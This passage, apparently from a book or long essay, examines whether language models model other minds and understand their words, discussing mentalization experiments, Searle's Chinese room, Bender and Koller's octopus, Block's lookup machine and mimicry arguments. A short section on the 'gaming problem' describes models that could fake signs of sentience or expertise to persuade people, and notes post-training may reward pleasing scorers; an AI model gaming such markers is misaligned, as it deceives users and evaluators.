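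An experiment with economic games shows how misleading such improvements can be. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had models play an employee who chooses in each round whether to work or shirk, while a computer opponent chooses whether to inspect. In one condition, the models had to predict the opponent's choice before making their own. This raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's average payoff from 14.2 to 22.4 points a round, although its predictions were worse than chance. DeepSeek's payoff rose from 18.0 to 25.1 with predictions no better than a coin toss. Whatever helped these two models, it wasn't an accurate idea of what the opponent would do. Groups that switched more often between working and shirking tended to earn more, so the instruction may have helped partly by making the models harder to predict. (GPT-5 did about as well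 as people in this game without the instruction, and better than people at rock-paper-scissors.)

A method that involves no perspective-taking also improves scores. You et al. had models record who saw each event and who knew that those people had seen it. An ordinary computer program then worked out the nested beliefs from fixed rules. With reasoning switched on, this raised average accuracy on the four-person questions from 60.5 to 83.2 per cent. The improvement does not show that the models had been using those rules all along. Likewise, an improvement from having a model take Noor's perspective does not show that it had already been doing so.

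### Oranges and romantic films

If models don't simulate people, they might have something like the theory that theory-theorists attribute to us. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*. They described a character, Jason, in a room with a box beside him and a basket about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has beliefs about the contents and likes some fruit more than others. GPT-4o had to predict which container he would open for each of the 243 combinations of beliefs, tastes and actual contents.

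GPT-4o's predictions came closest to those of a simple formula for human reasoning, which weighs what Jason wants and believes against the effort of walking. The formula gives "box" 85 per cent of the time, which makes the match less impressive. But a rule that always gives "box" matched GPT-4o less well, so GPT-4o was taking some account of Jason's mind.

Muchovej and colleagues then moved Jason's problem to a film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each is an action film, a romance or both. Every case with fruit has a counterpart with films, so someone with a general theory of how people choose should treat the two alike. The correlation between GPT-4o's predictions in the two settings was only 0.48. It was 0.78 when GPT-4o inferred what a character believed from what he did, but only 0.18 when it inferred what he liked.

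They also compared GPT-4o's explanations with its predictions. If it infers from Jason's walk to the basket that he likes oranges, it should also predict that a Jason who likes oranges will walk to the basket. In both settings, its predictions often didn't match its explanations. They concluded that GPT-4o is socially skilled but doesn't have an abstract or consistent theory of mind.

The comparison between fruit and films may be a little unfair, because many people would cross a room for an orange but wouldn't wait an extra 85 minutes for a romance. The mismatch between explanations and predictions is harder to excuse, and it counts against simulation. On Goldman's account, people explain an action by finding beliefs and wishes that would have led them to do the same, so a simulator should be able to predict the action from the beliefs and wishes in its own explanation.

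However, the version of GPT-4o in this experiment dates from May 2024, and OpenAI has since released GPT-5 and GPT-6. Muchovej and colleagues expected other language models to perform similarly, but they tested only GPT-4o. Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5, the models in Aoki and Kawahara's experiment, are also from 2024. Most of what we know about how language models work internally comes from old or small models, because the companies that make the best ones rarely let outsiders examine them.

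### The model's own beliefs, put to a second use

On the definition that combines resemblance and reuse, a model simulates Noor only if it works out her belief with the kind of mechanism that produces its own beliefs. A language model uses the same network for every question, whether it is about Noor, a painting or the boiling point of water, so reuse of the network as a whole is not enough to show simulation. Researchers would have to identify which part of the network forms the model's own beliefs and then show that the model also uses this part to work out Noor's belief.

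It isn't obvious what the model's own beliefs are. In Aoki and Kawahara's experiment they are the states it gets into when a story says "you". But a model that reads "You are working as a barista" isn't working as a barista, and it may treat "you" as one more character. (If the network is playing a persona, there is also the question of whether the beliefs belong to the persona.)

In Ackerman's game, the model is one of the players and has to decide what to do. If it leaves the room while others stay behind, someone may have moved things, so it should ask. Models that didn't write out their reasoning often failed to notice this. They were right about their own knowledge 61.5 per cent of the time and about their teammate's 95 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The young children in Wimmer's experiments showed the opposite pattern. They could tell what they knew themselves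 but denied that the other child knew. If a model worked out what others know by reusing its method for working out what it knows itself, it shouldn't do so much better with others.

The two questions weren't quite equivalent, though. The model could read about a swap that its teammate missed, but when the model itself was outside, it had nothing to read and had to realise that something might have happened anyway, which may simply be harder.

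Another candidate for the model's own belief is whatever it takes to be true in the story. When asked what is in the pitcher, it answers almond milk. To simulate Noor, it could run the same process on only the part of the story she witnessed and get oat milk. This is perhaps the most plausible way for a language model to simulate anyone. Steele and colleagues found a shared format for answers, which we would expect if the model did this, but also if it used a simple lookup. They also found separate switches for belief and for reality, which brings to mind the case of people with one mechanism for real beliefs and another for imagined ones. If the model turned out to use the same process to keep track of paintings, it would be odd to call that process its own way of forming beliefs.

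Two of the tests psychologists use on people would give clearer answers. One looks for paired deficits. People with Huntington's disease, for example, have trouble both feeling disgust and recognising it in others. Researchers could disable the parts of a network that it needs to work out what is in the pitcher from a partial description, and see whether it also gets Noor's belief wrong. They would need to check that the network can still recall a belief the text states outright. If it can't, they may only have damaged its ability to say "oat milk".

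The other test uses a quirk, as Stich and Nichols did with the lottery tickets. Suppose researchers trained a model to draw an odd conclusion, such as that any container with a blue lid is empty, and then asked it what Noor believes about a blue-lidded jar she has never opened. If the model simulates her, its answer should be that she thinks the jar is empty, though nothing in its training text suggests that people think this. If its answer is that she has no idea, it is probably relying on what it has learned about people. The researchers would have to make sure that the model hadn't learned that blue-lidded jars are empty and treated this as common knowledge.

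Until someone does experiments like these, lookups explain more than simulation does of what models do when they answer straight away. This may be different for a model that reasons in writing, because it can write "I'm Noor, I filled this with oat milk and I haven't looked since" and then draw the conclusion it would draw about any pitcher it had filled. That comes close to what Goldman describes, if the model gets its answer from those sentences. In Ackerman's game, models that called themselves "I" in their reasoning tended to judge their own knowledge better than those that wrote "you", although some repeatedly wrote "I" while wrongly claiming knowledge.

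## What it takes to understand one's own words

Suppose a language model correctly answers that Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk. However it got the answer, we can still ask whether it understands the sentence, but people who argue about this often mean different things by "understand". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-technology researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense. Some of the rest may have agreed with them about what the models can do but defined "understand" more strictly.

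When someone understands her own words, all of these are normally true:

- She knows what follows from what she says.
- She can go on using the words correctly in new cases.
- Her words are connected to the things they are about.
- She means to tell somebody something.
- She is conscious of what the words mean.

Philosophers have treated each of these as central to understanding, and four cases show how they differ, because only some of them hold in each case. Robert Brandom's parrot says "Raawk, that's red" whenever it sees something red. In a version of Hilary Putnam's example, Ruth can't tell a beech from an elm, but she tells her neighbour that the tree in her garden is a beech because a tree surgeon told her so. In John Searle's Chinese room, a man who knows no Chinese receives questions in Chinese characters, follows an English rulebook, and passes out answers as good as a native speaker's.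 In the last case, a chatbot tells someone that beeches lose their leaves in autumn.

### What follows from "red"

A parrot that says "That's red" when it sees something red is responding reliably to its surroundings, much as a thermostat responds to cold or iron responds to damp by rusting, but it draws no conclusions from the words. In *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, Brandom follows an earlier American philosopher, Wilfrid Sellars, in holding that a person who says "That's red" also knows what the claim follows from and what follows from it. For example, she knows that if a ball is scarlet then it is red, and that if it is red then it is coloured and isn't green. She needn't be able to state these rules, as long as she can tell good inferences from bad ones.

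On this view nobody can understand just one word, because knowing what "red" means includes knowing how it relates to "scarlet" and "green". Understanding also takes more than skill in logic. Only someone who knows what "west" and "east" mean can see that if Pittsburgh is west of Princeton, then Princeton is east of Pittsburgh. An examiner tests roughly this kind of understanding by asking about sunsets after the pupil has recited the line about scattering.

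Nelson, in *What Frege asked Alex the parrot*, objects to Brandom's comparison of talking parrots with thermostats. The psychologist Irene Pepperberg taught Alex, an African grey, to answer questions such as how many blue blocks were on a tray of mixed objects, which is well beyond what a thermostat can do. So Brandom may be wrong about some parrots, but a bird that could only say "red" would still fail his test.

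Ruth passes in part. She can infer that she has a tree and will have leaves to rake, but she couldn't say what would make it an elm. The man in the room can get from the Chinese word for "scarlet" to the Chinese word for "red" if his rulebook is good enough. But if someone pushes a note under the door saying in Chinese that the building is on fire, he will look up a reply and stay where he is.

A language model does well on this test, since text is full of inferences. It may still have gaps, as the older GPT-4o did when its predictions about Jason didn't match its explanations. Learning by imitation helps with inference. A child learns that scarlet things are red by hearing how people use the two words, and a model can learn it from how people write. Learning how people argue for and against a sentence often teaches what follows from it, though copying the sentence alone does not.

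### Going on in the same way

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a teacher showing a pupil how to write a number series by adding 2. The pupil writes every number correctly up to 1000, then continues with 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil says that he is going on in the same way.

Everything the pupil wrote up to 1000 fits both "add 2" and "add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that". However many examples the teacher gives, some other rule will fit them all and differ at the next number. A formula doesn't solve the problem, because the pupil could apply it in his own way too. Wittgenstein concluded that understanding the series isn't a matter of having the right picture or feeling in one's head. We say someone understands it if he can continue it as people who have learned the practice do.

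Knowing a list of words by heart doesn't include being able to apply them to things. A two-year-old who recites "one, two, three" can keep reciting but can't hand over three fish. The parrot may correctly say "red" when it first sees a fire engine, but probably not when it sees red hair, which is closer to orange. Ruth can keep talking about beeches, but she won't be able to tell whether the next tree on her walk is one. The man in the room can answer any new written question, but he couldn't pick out a hamburger if someone asked him for one in Chinese.

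Language models use words correctly in many new cases, though sometimes only within limits, as with questions about nested beliefs (what one person believes about another's beliefs). People did even worse than the models on the hardest of those questions, and nobody concludes that people don't know what "believe" means.

Repetition can't give a learner this ability, because nobody has yet shown the learner the next case. But what counts as correct still depends on other people. "Ringed" is a mistake only because English speakers say "rang". A learner who ignored what others say could get new cases right only by luck, so this kind of understanding also depends on a form of imitation.

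### The octopus on the telegraph cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, set out the argument from form a year before the stochastic parrots paper. They imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. He knows no English but is good at statistics, and he learns to predict how B will reply to A. Then he cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

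The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, he has no idea what a coconut is, but he replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B often said that about similar messages. Then a bear attacks A, and when she asks how to defend herself with only a couple of sticks, the octopus can't help.

The argument has four steps:

1. A language model learns only from form, such as characters in a file. (Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings.)
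2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language. They write it as a set M of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is something a speaker can intend to communicate with it. To understand e is to get from e to i.
3. Form alone doesn't contain enough information to learn this relation.
4. So a language model can't learn meaning, however much text it reads.

Two more examples support the third step. In one, a model trained on all the Java programs on the internet, but on no examples of them running, is asked to predict a program's output. In the other, a model trained on a lot of English text and a lot of photos, with nothing linking the two, is asked how many dogs in a photo are jumping. Bender and Koller admit that these tests seem unfair, but say that this is their point, because anyone who knew what the code or the question meant could do the task, and the training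 left out what the model needed.

They also predicted that such a system would eventually reveal its lack of understanding. When they told GPT-2 about the bear, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" A current chatbot would probably give sensible advice. It has been trained on far more text about bears than two islanders would ever send each other, but Bender and Koller thought the amount of text made no difference. They argued that people always have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. That doesn't follow, since Berko's children had heard a limited number of plurals and could still say "wugs". The prediction about behaviour looks wrong, but the claim about meaning could still be true, since a system might give good advice about bears without knowing what a bear is.

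Bender and Koller made a more damaging concession about Java, which is that a model could in principle learn what programs do from the tests in public code, since these specify what a program should output for a given input. They argued that developers would first have to equip the model to recognise and interpret the tests. But a network that can learn other patterns in code could presumably learn this one, and ordinary text has equivalents, such as a recipe followed by comments from people whose cake collapsed.

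### What makes something a postage stamp

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, think that a word gets most of its meaning from how its concept relates to other concepts, which philosophers call its conceptual role. They don't think meaning has to be a relation to something outside language, since "perpetual motion machine" means something although there can't be one. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" depends more on how stamps relate to payment and delivery than on what they look like. A country could print stamps on glass or make them larger than a house, and intelligent ants might use smells. These would still be stamps, because people (or ants) would pay for them and attach them to letters to have the letters delivered.

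On this view the octopus knows quite a lot about coconuts. He may know that they grow on trees and that A can throw them, although he doesn't know what they look like. Similarly, people's word "water" already had a meaning before they discovered that water is H₂O, and chemistry added to that meaning. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference, the link between a word and the thing it stands for, as a part of a concept's role that only some concepts have.

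They think that a model can learn such roles from text because people's concepts helped to produce the text, just as one can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity causes them. There is some evidence for this. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues (2021) found that models trained on text had learned much of how colours relate to each other. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick found that a few examples linking words to actual colours or directions helped large models to link other words correctly.

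Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reply that the same relations can hold among different things. For example, "A and B" is true only if both A and B are true. An electrical circuit can follow the same pattern, with current on or off instead of true or false, but its states don't mean anything. So a model that follows the rules for "and" means "and" by the word only if the sentences it joins already mean something.

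This is a good objection to the idea that relations alone are enough. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) likewise concludes that even an account of meaning based on inference needs some interaction with the world. But the colour experiments suggest that a system with the right relations needs very little else to connect its words to things.

### Ants, Luke and Peano

Ruth has never learned which trees are beeches, yet her word "beech" refers to them. If she points at an elm and says "That's a beech", she is wrong, which she couldn't be if her word covered both trees. According to Putnam, her word refers to beeches because she defers to experts and uses it for whatever they use it for.

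Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this idea to language models. They imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts a friend the same sentence. He has read only one sentence about Peano, which wrongly credited him with Gödel's proof. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano. Luke's only real belief about Peano fits Gödel better, so that belief can't be what connects the name to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen say the connection comes from the name's history, because Luke got the name from people who got it from others, and so on back to Peano.

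A model's training text also has this kind of history. The octopus got "coconut" from people who had held coconuts. If that history is enough for a word to refer, his word refers to coconuts even though he couldn't pick one out, whether or not he could have learned the connection from form.

The question then is whether a language model belongs to the community whose words it uses. Mandelkern and Linzen leave this open, but ask us to imagine Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and knows the world only through text on a screen. If he learned to write "Get me out of here!" and to chat about Peano, most people would say he was talking about Peano.

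History can't be quite enough, because the parrot also got "red" from people who use it for red things, and few people would conclude that it is talking about colours. The philosopher Saul Kripke added the condition that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the people she got it from. If she hears about Napoleon and decides to call her pet aardvark Napoleon, she isn't referring to the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use this condition against the models. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that some such intention may be necessary, but only a very minimal one, since small children meet the condition without any idea of a linguistic community.

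In this sense, copying makes understanding possible. Luke can talk about Peano because he took over other people's use of the name, whereas the aardvark's owner departed from it. But a speaker's words can refer even if the speaker understands little. Luke knows next to nothing about Peano, and the man in the Chinese room may well be passing out notes about hamburgers without knowing it.

### Meaning to say something

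When Ruth tells her neighbour "It's a beech", she intends him to believe it, partly because he recognises that intention. If she only left a leaf on the table and he worked out from it that she has a beech, she wouldn't have told him anything. In 1957 the British philosopher Paul Grice made intentions like Ruth's when she speaks the basis of what speakers mean. This explains how people communicate things that their words don't strictly mean. Bender and Koller borrow an example from Herbert Clark, in which a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon" for the camera. The person has to work out that the photographer wants a hand inside the coat.

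Ruth passes this test easily, although she can't recognise a beech. The parrot may want a nut, but it presumably doesn't want its trainer to recognise an intention to inform him about colours. The man in the room intends to follow the rulebook, but he can't intend to say that somebody didn't eat a hamburger, because he doesn't know that the story has one in it.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that chatbots fail in the same way and that their sentences therefore have no meaning. In their example, Sita mistakes a cricket bat stuck in a window for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window", though everyone else can see what it is. Most people would judge her statement false, so her intention must have determined what "bat" meant. A chatbot has no such intention, they argue, so when it says that a bat is a mammal that can fly, nothing determines which kind of bat it means. Readers supply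 a meaning, as they might for ant tracks that happened to form the same words.

Their evidence that models lack intentions is weaker. They point out that a model encodes "bat" the same way whether the text is about animals or cricket, but this is true only of the initial encoding. As the network processes a sentence, it builds a representation of each word that depends on the words around it, so the state for "bat" can differ a great deal between a passage about caves and one about cricket.

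Hattiangadi and Schoubye also don't require speakers to think about their intentions. On their account, Sita intends to communicate something if her thought of it explains what she says. Researchers can look for something comparable in models, and the state that controlled the answer about Anna's cup is one candidate. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would reply that such states represent only tokens, but whether they represent anything more is the point in dispute.

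Piantadosi and Hill distinguish the intention to express a certain content from the intention to achieve something by saying it. They think language models have the first and probably a limited, implicit version of the second. Grice's full requirement, which includes the listener's recognition of the intention, is harder to meet. In Ackerman's game, some models wasted messages on well-informed teammates, so they weren't keeping good track of what their listeners needed to hear.

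Learning words by imitation doesn't settle whether a speaker means them, since people can fully mean a borrowed phrase. Pretraining doesn't reward a model for communicating anything to anyone, but post-training rewards answers that people find helpful. That could produce something like an intention to inform, or only an aim of pleasing whoever scores the answers.

### The man in the Chinese room

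Searle devised the room as a reply to researchers at Yale whose program answered questions about simple stories. In one of them, a man's hamburger arrives burned and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. The program could work out that he hadn't eaten it, and some people said that it understood the story. The argument in Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, runs roughly as follows:

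1. If running the right program is enough for understanding Chinese, then anyone who runs that program understands Chinese.
2. The man in the room runs the program and doesn't understand Chinese.
3. So running a program isn't enough.

Searle accepted that machines can think, since he regarded brains as machines. He thought brains produce understanding through their biology, and that some other material might do it too, but never just by running a program.

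Many critics reply that the man is only one part of a system, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system understands. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and leave the room. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for hamburger.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a better version of the reply. Suppose somebody asks in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers won't be about Searle's height or Searle's breakfast. If anyone understands the questions, it is a different person, whom the program creates and Searle merely keeps running, so Searle's ignorance of Chinese proves nothing about that person. Searle thought this absurd. One can also describe his stomach as processing information, he said, and nobody thinks that it understands anything.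 (Nobody has had a conversation with a stomach, though.)

The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland compared the Chinese room to a dark room where someone is waving a magnet. Light consists of electromagnetic waves, but the magnet moves far too slowly to produce any that we can see, so the darkness could mislead us into thinking that light is something else. A man with a rulebook might need years to answer one question, so our impression that nothing in the Chinese room understands may be equally misleading.

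The thought experiment makes it very plausible that the man doesn't understand, but it gives much less reason to think that nothing else does. The man is certain he doesn't understand because he would be aware of it if he did, and Searle later restated the conclusion in terms of consciousness. According to the encyclopedia, the original argument doesn't directly support this restatement, since someone could hold that a program creates understanding without creating consciousness.

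There is still a case for counting conscious grasp as a kind of understanding. If a singer learns an Italian aria syllable by syllable and then hears a translation, something changes for her even if she sings it exactly as before. But consciousness isn't enough for understanding, since the parrot probably experiences red without understanding the word "red". Ruth, by contrast, is aware that she means whatever tree the tree surgeon meant.

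There is no agreed way to tell whether a language model is conscious of anything, and asking it doesn't help. According to the encyclopedia, ChatGPT answered that it understood English words and, minutes later, that it lacked genuine comprehension. A model's statements about its experience are poor evidence because it learned to imitate text that is full of people's descriptions of their own. Imitation doesn't rule out conscious understanding, though, and Searle's argument would apply just as much to a program that had never learned from people.

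### Pictures, tools and robots

Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn some meaning if its training data linked text to something else, such as pictures or signs that a conversation had succeeded. Many current chatbots learn from images, and developers reward them for code that works. The octopus argument therefore doesn't apply to them as it stands. They can count the jumping dogs in the photo and, with the right tools, run a Java program to see what it does.

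In Sellars's theory of observation, as Brandom explains it, an observer must respond reliably to what is there and be able to reason about it. Brandom's parrot can respond to red things, but like an instrument, it can't reason about them. A model trained only on text may be able to do that reasoning, but it has no way to respond to a red thing. A model that has also learned from pictures can do both, since it can say that a ball is red and conclude that it isn't green.

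When a language model can use tools, its words have consequences. If it tries to book a table, gets an error message and tries another restaurant, it is using words to get something done and correcting itself when they fail. That brings it closer to a speaker with intentions, and the error lets it check whether it has continued correctly.

Searle expected this argument and rejected it. He imagined the man inside a robot, where some of the Chinese symbols come from a camera and others move the robot's arms. The man doesn't know this and goes on matching symbols as before. If Searle is right, adding a camera won't give a program conscious understanding. But his reply again assumes that only the man could understand, and it doesn't show that the robot can't pick out a coconut.

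The forum post *The case for GPT understanding language, by way of understanding the world* argues the opposite, that a system could learn about the world from words. Vision also begins with patches of colour that mean nothing individually, yet if a system learned to predict video very well, most people would accept that it had learned something about chairs and trees. A commenter objected that people also act on the world and don't just watch it. How children learn gives this objection some support. Bender and Koller mention Dutch children who often watched German television and didn't learn German, despite the pictures. But children watch far less television than a model reads text, so their failure doesn't show what a network can learn from watching.

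### Treating a chatbot as if it understands

When a woman runs towards a bus stop as a bus pulls in, we assume that she wants to catch it and predict that she will wave to the driver, though we know nothing about what is happening in her brain. Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues argue in *Large Language Models* (2023) that we can take the same stance towards language models. In their view, nobody can observe another person's understanding. We attribute it to people because this helps us to explain and predict what they do, and we need no further justification to attribute it to a chatbot if that helps us to deal with it. For example, a user who realises that the chatbot "thinks I mean Paris in Texas" knows what to type next, which a description of the network wouldn't tell her.

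This doesn't allow people to attribute understanding to anything they like. Someone who thought the parrot understood "red" would wrongly expect it to object when its trainer called a tomato green. Engineers landing a rover on Mars do better with physics than with guesses about what the rover wants.

Van Dijk and colleagues also criticise the Chinese room on these grounds, saying that someone outside couldn't tell if a Chinese speaker replaced the man. That is true of ordinary questions, but not of the note about the fire, because a Chinese speaker would run. Treating the room as a Chinese speaker helps us predict its replies, but treating the man as one would lead us to predict, wrongly, that he will leave the building.

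The pragmatic view therefore gives different answers for different purposes. Van Dijk and colleagues accept this and say that scientists may reasonably want more than everyday users do. For example, scientists may want talk of a model's beliefs to fit what neuroscientists know about beliefs in brains. Critics like Searle would object that whether something understands can't depend on what is convenient for us to assume, though even they rely on behaviour to decide whether a stranger understands English.

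On this view, how a system learned to talk matters only if it makes our predictions wrong, as it sometimes does. For example, when a chatbot playing twenty questions says it has thought of an object, a user will expect it to stick to that object, but it may not have chosen one.

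## From plausible text to understanding

A man whose boiler keeps losing pressure writes to the manufacturer's helpline. The helpline asks whether the pressure rises sharply when the heating comes on. When he says it does, the helpline explains that the expansion vessel, a small tank containing a cushion of air, has probably lost its air. Nearly anyone would conclude that whoever wrote this understands boilers. If the man then learns that a chatbot wrote the replies, he has to decide whether that conclusion still holds.

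The argument for keeping it goes like this:

1. The system talks as a speaker who understood would talk.
2. The best explanation for this is that it understands.
3. So it probably understands.

Turing's oral examiner reasons in the same way about a pupil. A critic can challenge the first premise by finding questions the system answers badly, or the second by finding another explanation for the good answers.

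### Passing as a person

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran Turing's imitation game with 126 psychology students and 158 paid participants recruited through the website Prolific. In each game, an interrogator had two text conversations side by side, one with a person and one with a program. Both were meant to seem human, and after five minutes the interrogator judged which was the person. The analysis covered 1,023 games, which were typically about eight messages long.

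The programs included GPT-4.5, Llama-3.1-405B, the older GPT-4o and ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that picks out keywords and replies with stock phrases. In some games, GPT-4.5 and Llama had instructions to play a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang and never ends a sentence with a full stop. The table shows how often interrogators took each program for the person. Interrogators who couldn't tell the difference would be expected to choose the program about half the time.

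| Program | All games | Students | Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| Llama with the persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| Llama without it | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without it | 21% | 17% | 25% |

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human over a real person nearly three times out of four when it was given a persona to play, but half as often when it wasn't. A page of instructions about slang can't have doubled what the model understood, and the model was even instructed not to show much knowledge of the world.

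The interrogators mostly weren't testing for understanding. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Interrogators who decided that a witness was human because it didn't know something were right unusually often, and some judged ELIZA to be human because they thought no AI would be so rude. Jones and Bergen call the test a measure of humanlikeness rather than a direct test of intelligence. Their result shows that a program can make small talk as a typical speaker would, which Hanson believed people could do without much thought. It is little evidence of whether the program could answer Turing's questions on the sonnet.

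### A machine that looks up every reply

Even a perfect imitation of conversation might not show understanding. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the American philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could converse for an hour on any subject without thinking. To build it, a large team of programmers lists every conversation that people could type in an hour, keeping only those in which one side's remarks all make sense. They might write that side's remarks as Block's Aunt Bertha would, to keep the style consistent.

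When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types the second sentence. After the interrogator's next remark, it looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. The machine could diagnose the boiler and answer any follow-up question, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because any clever pun it makes is one that a programmer thought of.

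Some people would object that he is just giving "intelligent" a new meaning. He answers with the example of someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by giving each the other's moves. Once we know how the trick works, we stop admiring the player, without needing a new meaning of "intelligent".

The list would have far more entries than the observable universe has atoms, which is about 10⁸⁰. Block cites an estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and arbitrarily assumes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations.

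That doesn't worry Block, because he was attacking a definition. If intelligence simply *is* the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever someone says, then a single possible machine with that capacity and no intelligence refutes the definition, even if nobody could build it. (*Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes this, and puts the machine's lack of intelligence down to its linguistic behaviour rather than what happens inside it.)

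The argument about the helpline, though, is only meant to show that the chatbot *probably* understands, not to define understanding. A machine that can't exist isn't a rival explanation for a real chatbot's messages. The size of the list even supports the argument a little. Even if a network had a hundred trillion adjustable numbers and each could store a whole conversation, it would hold only one in 10¹⁴⁸⁶ of the conversations on the list. So when a language model replies sensibly in a conversation that nobody has had before, it can't be looking the conversation up. It must be using something far smaller than the list, such as patterns that hold across many conversations.

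Those patterns might still be shallow. Block suggests that a smaller store of conversations, combined with tricks like ELIZA's, might do as well as most people, who get bored and ramble in a long test. This is a more realistic alternative to understanding, and five minutes of small talk can't rule it out.

### Butterflies and state capitals

A better-known objection is that language models merely mimic people who understand. *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness* (Schwitzgebel and Pober, 2026) explains the problem with trusting a mimic. In the textbook example, which simplifies the real relationship between the two species, monarch butterflies are toxic and birds learn to avoid their wing pattern. Viceroy butterflies have evolved a similar pattern, which protects them because birds take them for monarchs. The pattern is good evidence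 that a monarch is toxic but not that a viceroy is, because viceroys have it because of how birds react to it, whether or not they are toxic.

Their argument about AI has three steps:

1. If something is a mimic, its outward features aren't normally enough to show that it has the hidden feature they indicate in the original.
2. Many AI systems mimic the outward signs of consciousness.
3. So we can't infer that these systems are conscious from signs that would show it in a person.

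Schwitzgebel and Pober are mainly interested in consciousness, but one of their examples is about knowledge. A person who writes that the capital of California is Sacramento normally shows that she knows it. ChatGPT writes the same sentence because its training favoured text that resembles what people write and that readers will take as meaningful. If everyone had written "San Francisco", a model with only pretraining would write that too, whichever city was actually the capital.

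The argument leaves open the possibility that ChatGPT knows the capital. A viceroy could likewise be toxic, for instance if the easiest way to make its wing pattern involved a poisonous chemical. But someone who claims that a mimic has the hidden feature needs either direct evidence of it or a reason to think that the outward feature requires it.

Schwitzgebel and Pober accept that models are no longer pure mimics, since post-training can reward them for being right or achieving a goal. But they think the models' core abilities still come from mimicry in pretraining. This part of their argument weakens as developers rely more on post-training, and Schwitzgebel and Pober say it wouldn't apply to a model that had learned mainly by interacting with the world.

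How well the argument applies to understanding depends on what we mean by understanding. Conscious grasp of a word's meaning is like the butterfly's poison, because something could presumably show every outward sign of it without having it. Drawing correct inferences and using words correctly in new cases are more like speed, because an animal that mimicked a cheetah by keeping up with it for a whole race would be fast, whatever the reason it evolved to do so. The intention to tell somebody something is harder to classify, because it is a hidden state, but a speaker without it should eventually start telling people things they already know.

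A mimic can fake an ability if nobody tests all of it. A language model might, for example, have learned to draw only the inferences that people usually ask for.

### Gaming the criteria

The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch raised a related problem about sentience, the capacity to have feelings. According to an extract from their essay in YFile (2023), no single test shows that an animal is sentient, so scientists look for many markers in its behaviour and body. In one experiment described in Scientific American's *Could Pain Help Test AI for Sentience?*, researchers gave hermit crabs electric shocks and noted how strong a shock it took to make them leave their shells.

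Unlike a crab, a language model has been trained on an enormous amount of text about how creatures in pain behave. According to Built In's *Testing for Sentience in AI*, a chatbot that shows the markers of sentience may be sentient, or it may have learned how to persuade us that it is. This ambiguity is called the gaming problem. An extract published by LSE (2023) adds that a system without feelings could have many objectives that such persuasion would serve. For example, a companion app might keep more subscribers if they believed that it missed them.

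*The edge of sentience in AI*, SelfAwarePatterns' review of Birch's book, reports his view that intelligent animals have more ways to make their sentience obvious. In a language model, the same abilities would make the problem worse, because the model would be better at gaming the markers of sentience.

We also look for signs of understanding, such as a clear definition or a well-chosen example. Pretraining text is full of these, and in post-training people may reward answers for sounding expert. Many exam questions and their answers are on the internet. So a model could learn to satisfy an examiner who asks the usual questions, just as a pupil can.

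But gaming an exam about boilers would stop working if the examiner could ask anything and check the answers against real boilers. To pass, a system would have to be right about boilers, including ones nobody has written about. An examiner can't check answers about pain in this way.

*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) argues that if a mimic passed every test anyone could observe, consistency would require us to judge it as we judge people. That may be right about such a mimic, but today's chatbots have passed only some of those tests.

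### How much a good answer proves

These objections all propose that something other than understanding produced the text. To see how much they matter, we can write the inference as a rule about odds:

odds afterwards = odds before × p(text | understands) / p(text | merely imitates)

A mere imitator here is a system that has learned what people usually say about boilers but not how boilers work. Suppose that before reading any messages, the man thinks the odds that the helpline understands boilers are 1 to 4, or 20 per cent. He thinks a system that understood boilers would give the advice about the expansion vessel with probability 0.9, and an imitator would give it with probability 0.6, because it is on hundreds of websites. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.5, so once he reads the advice, the odds rise to 1.5 to 4, or 27 per cent.

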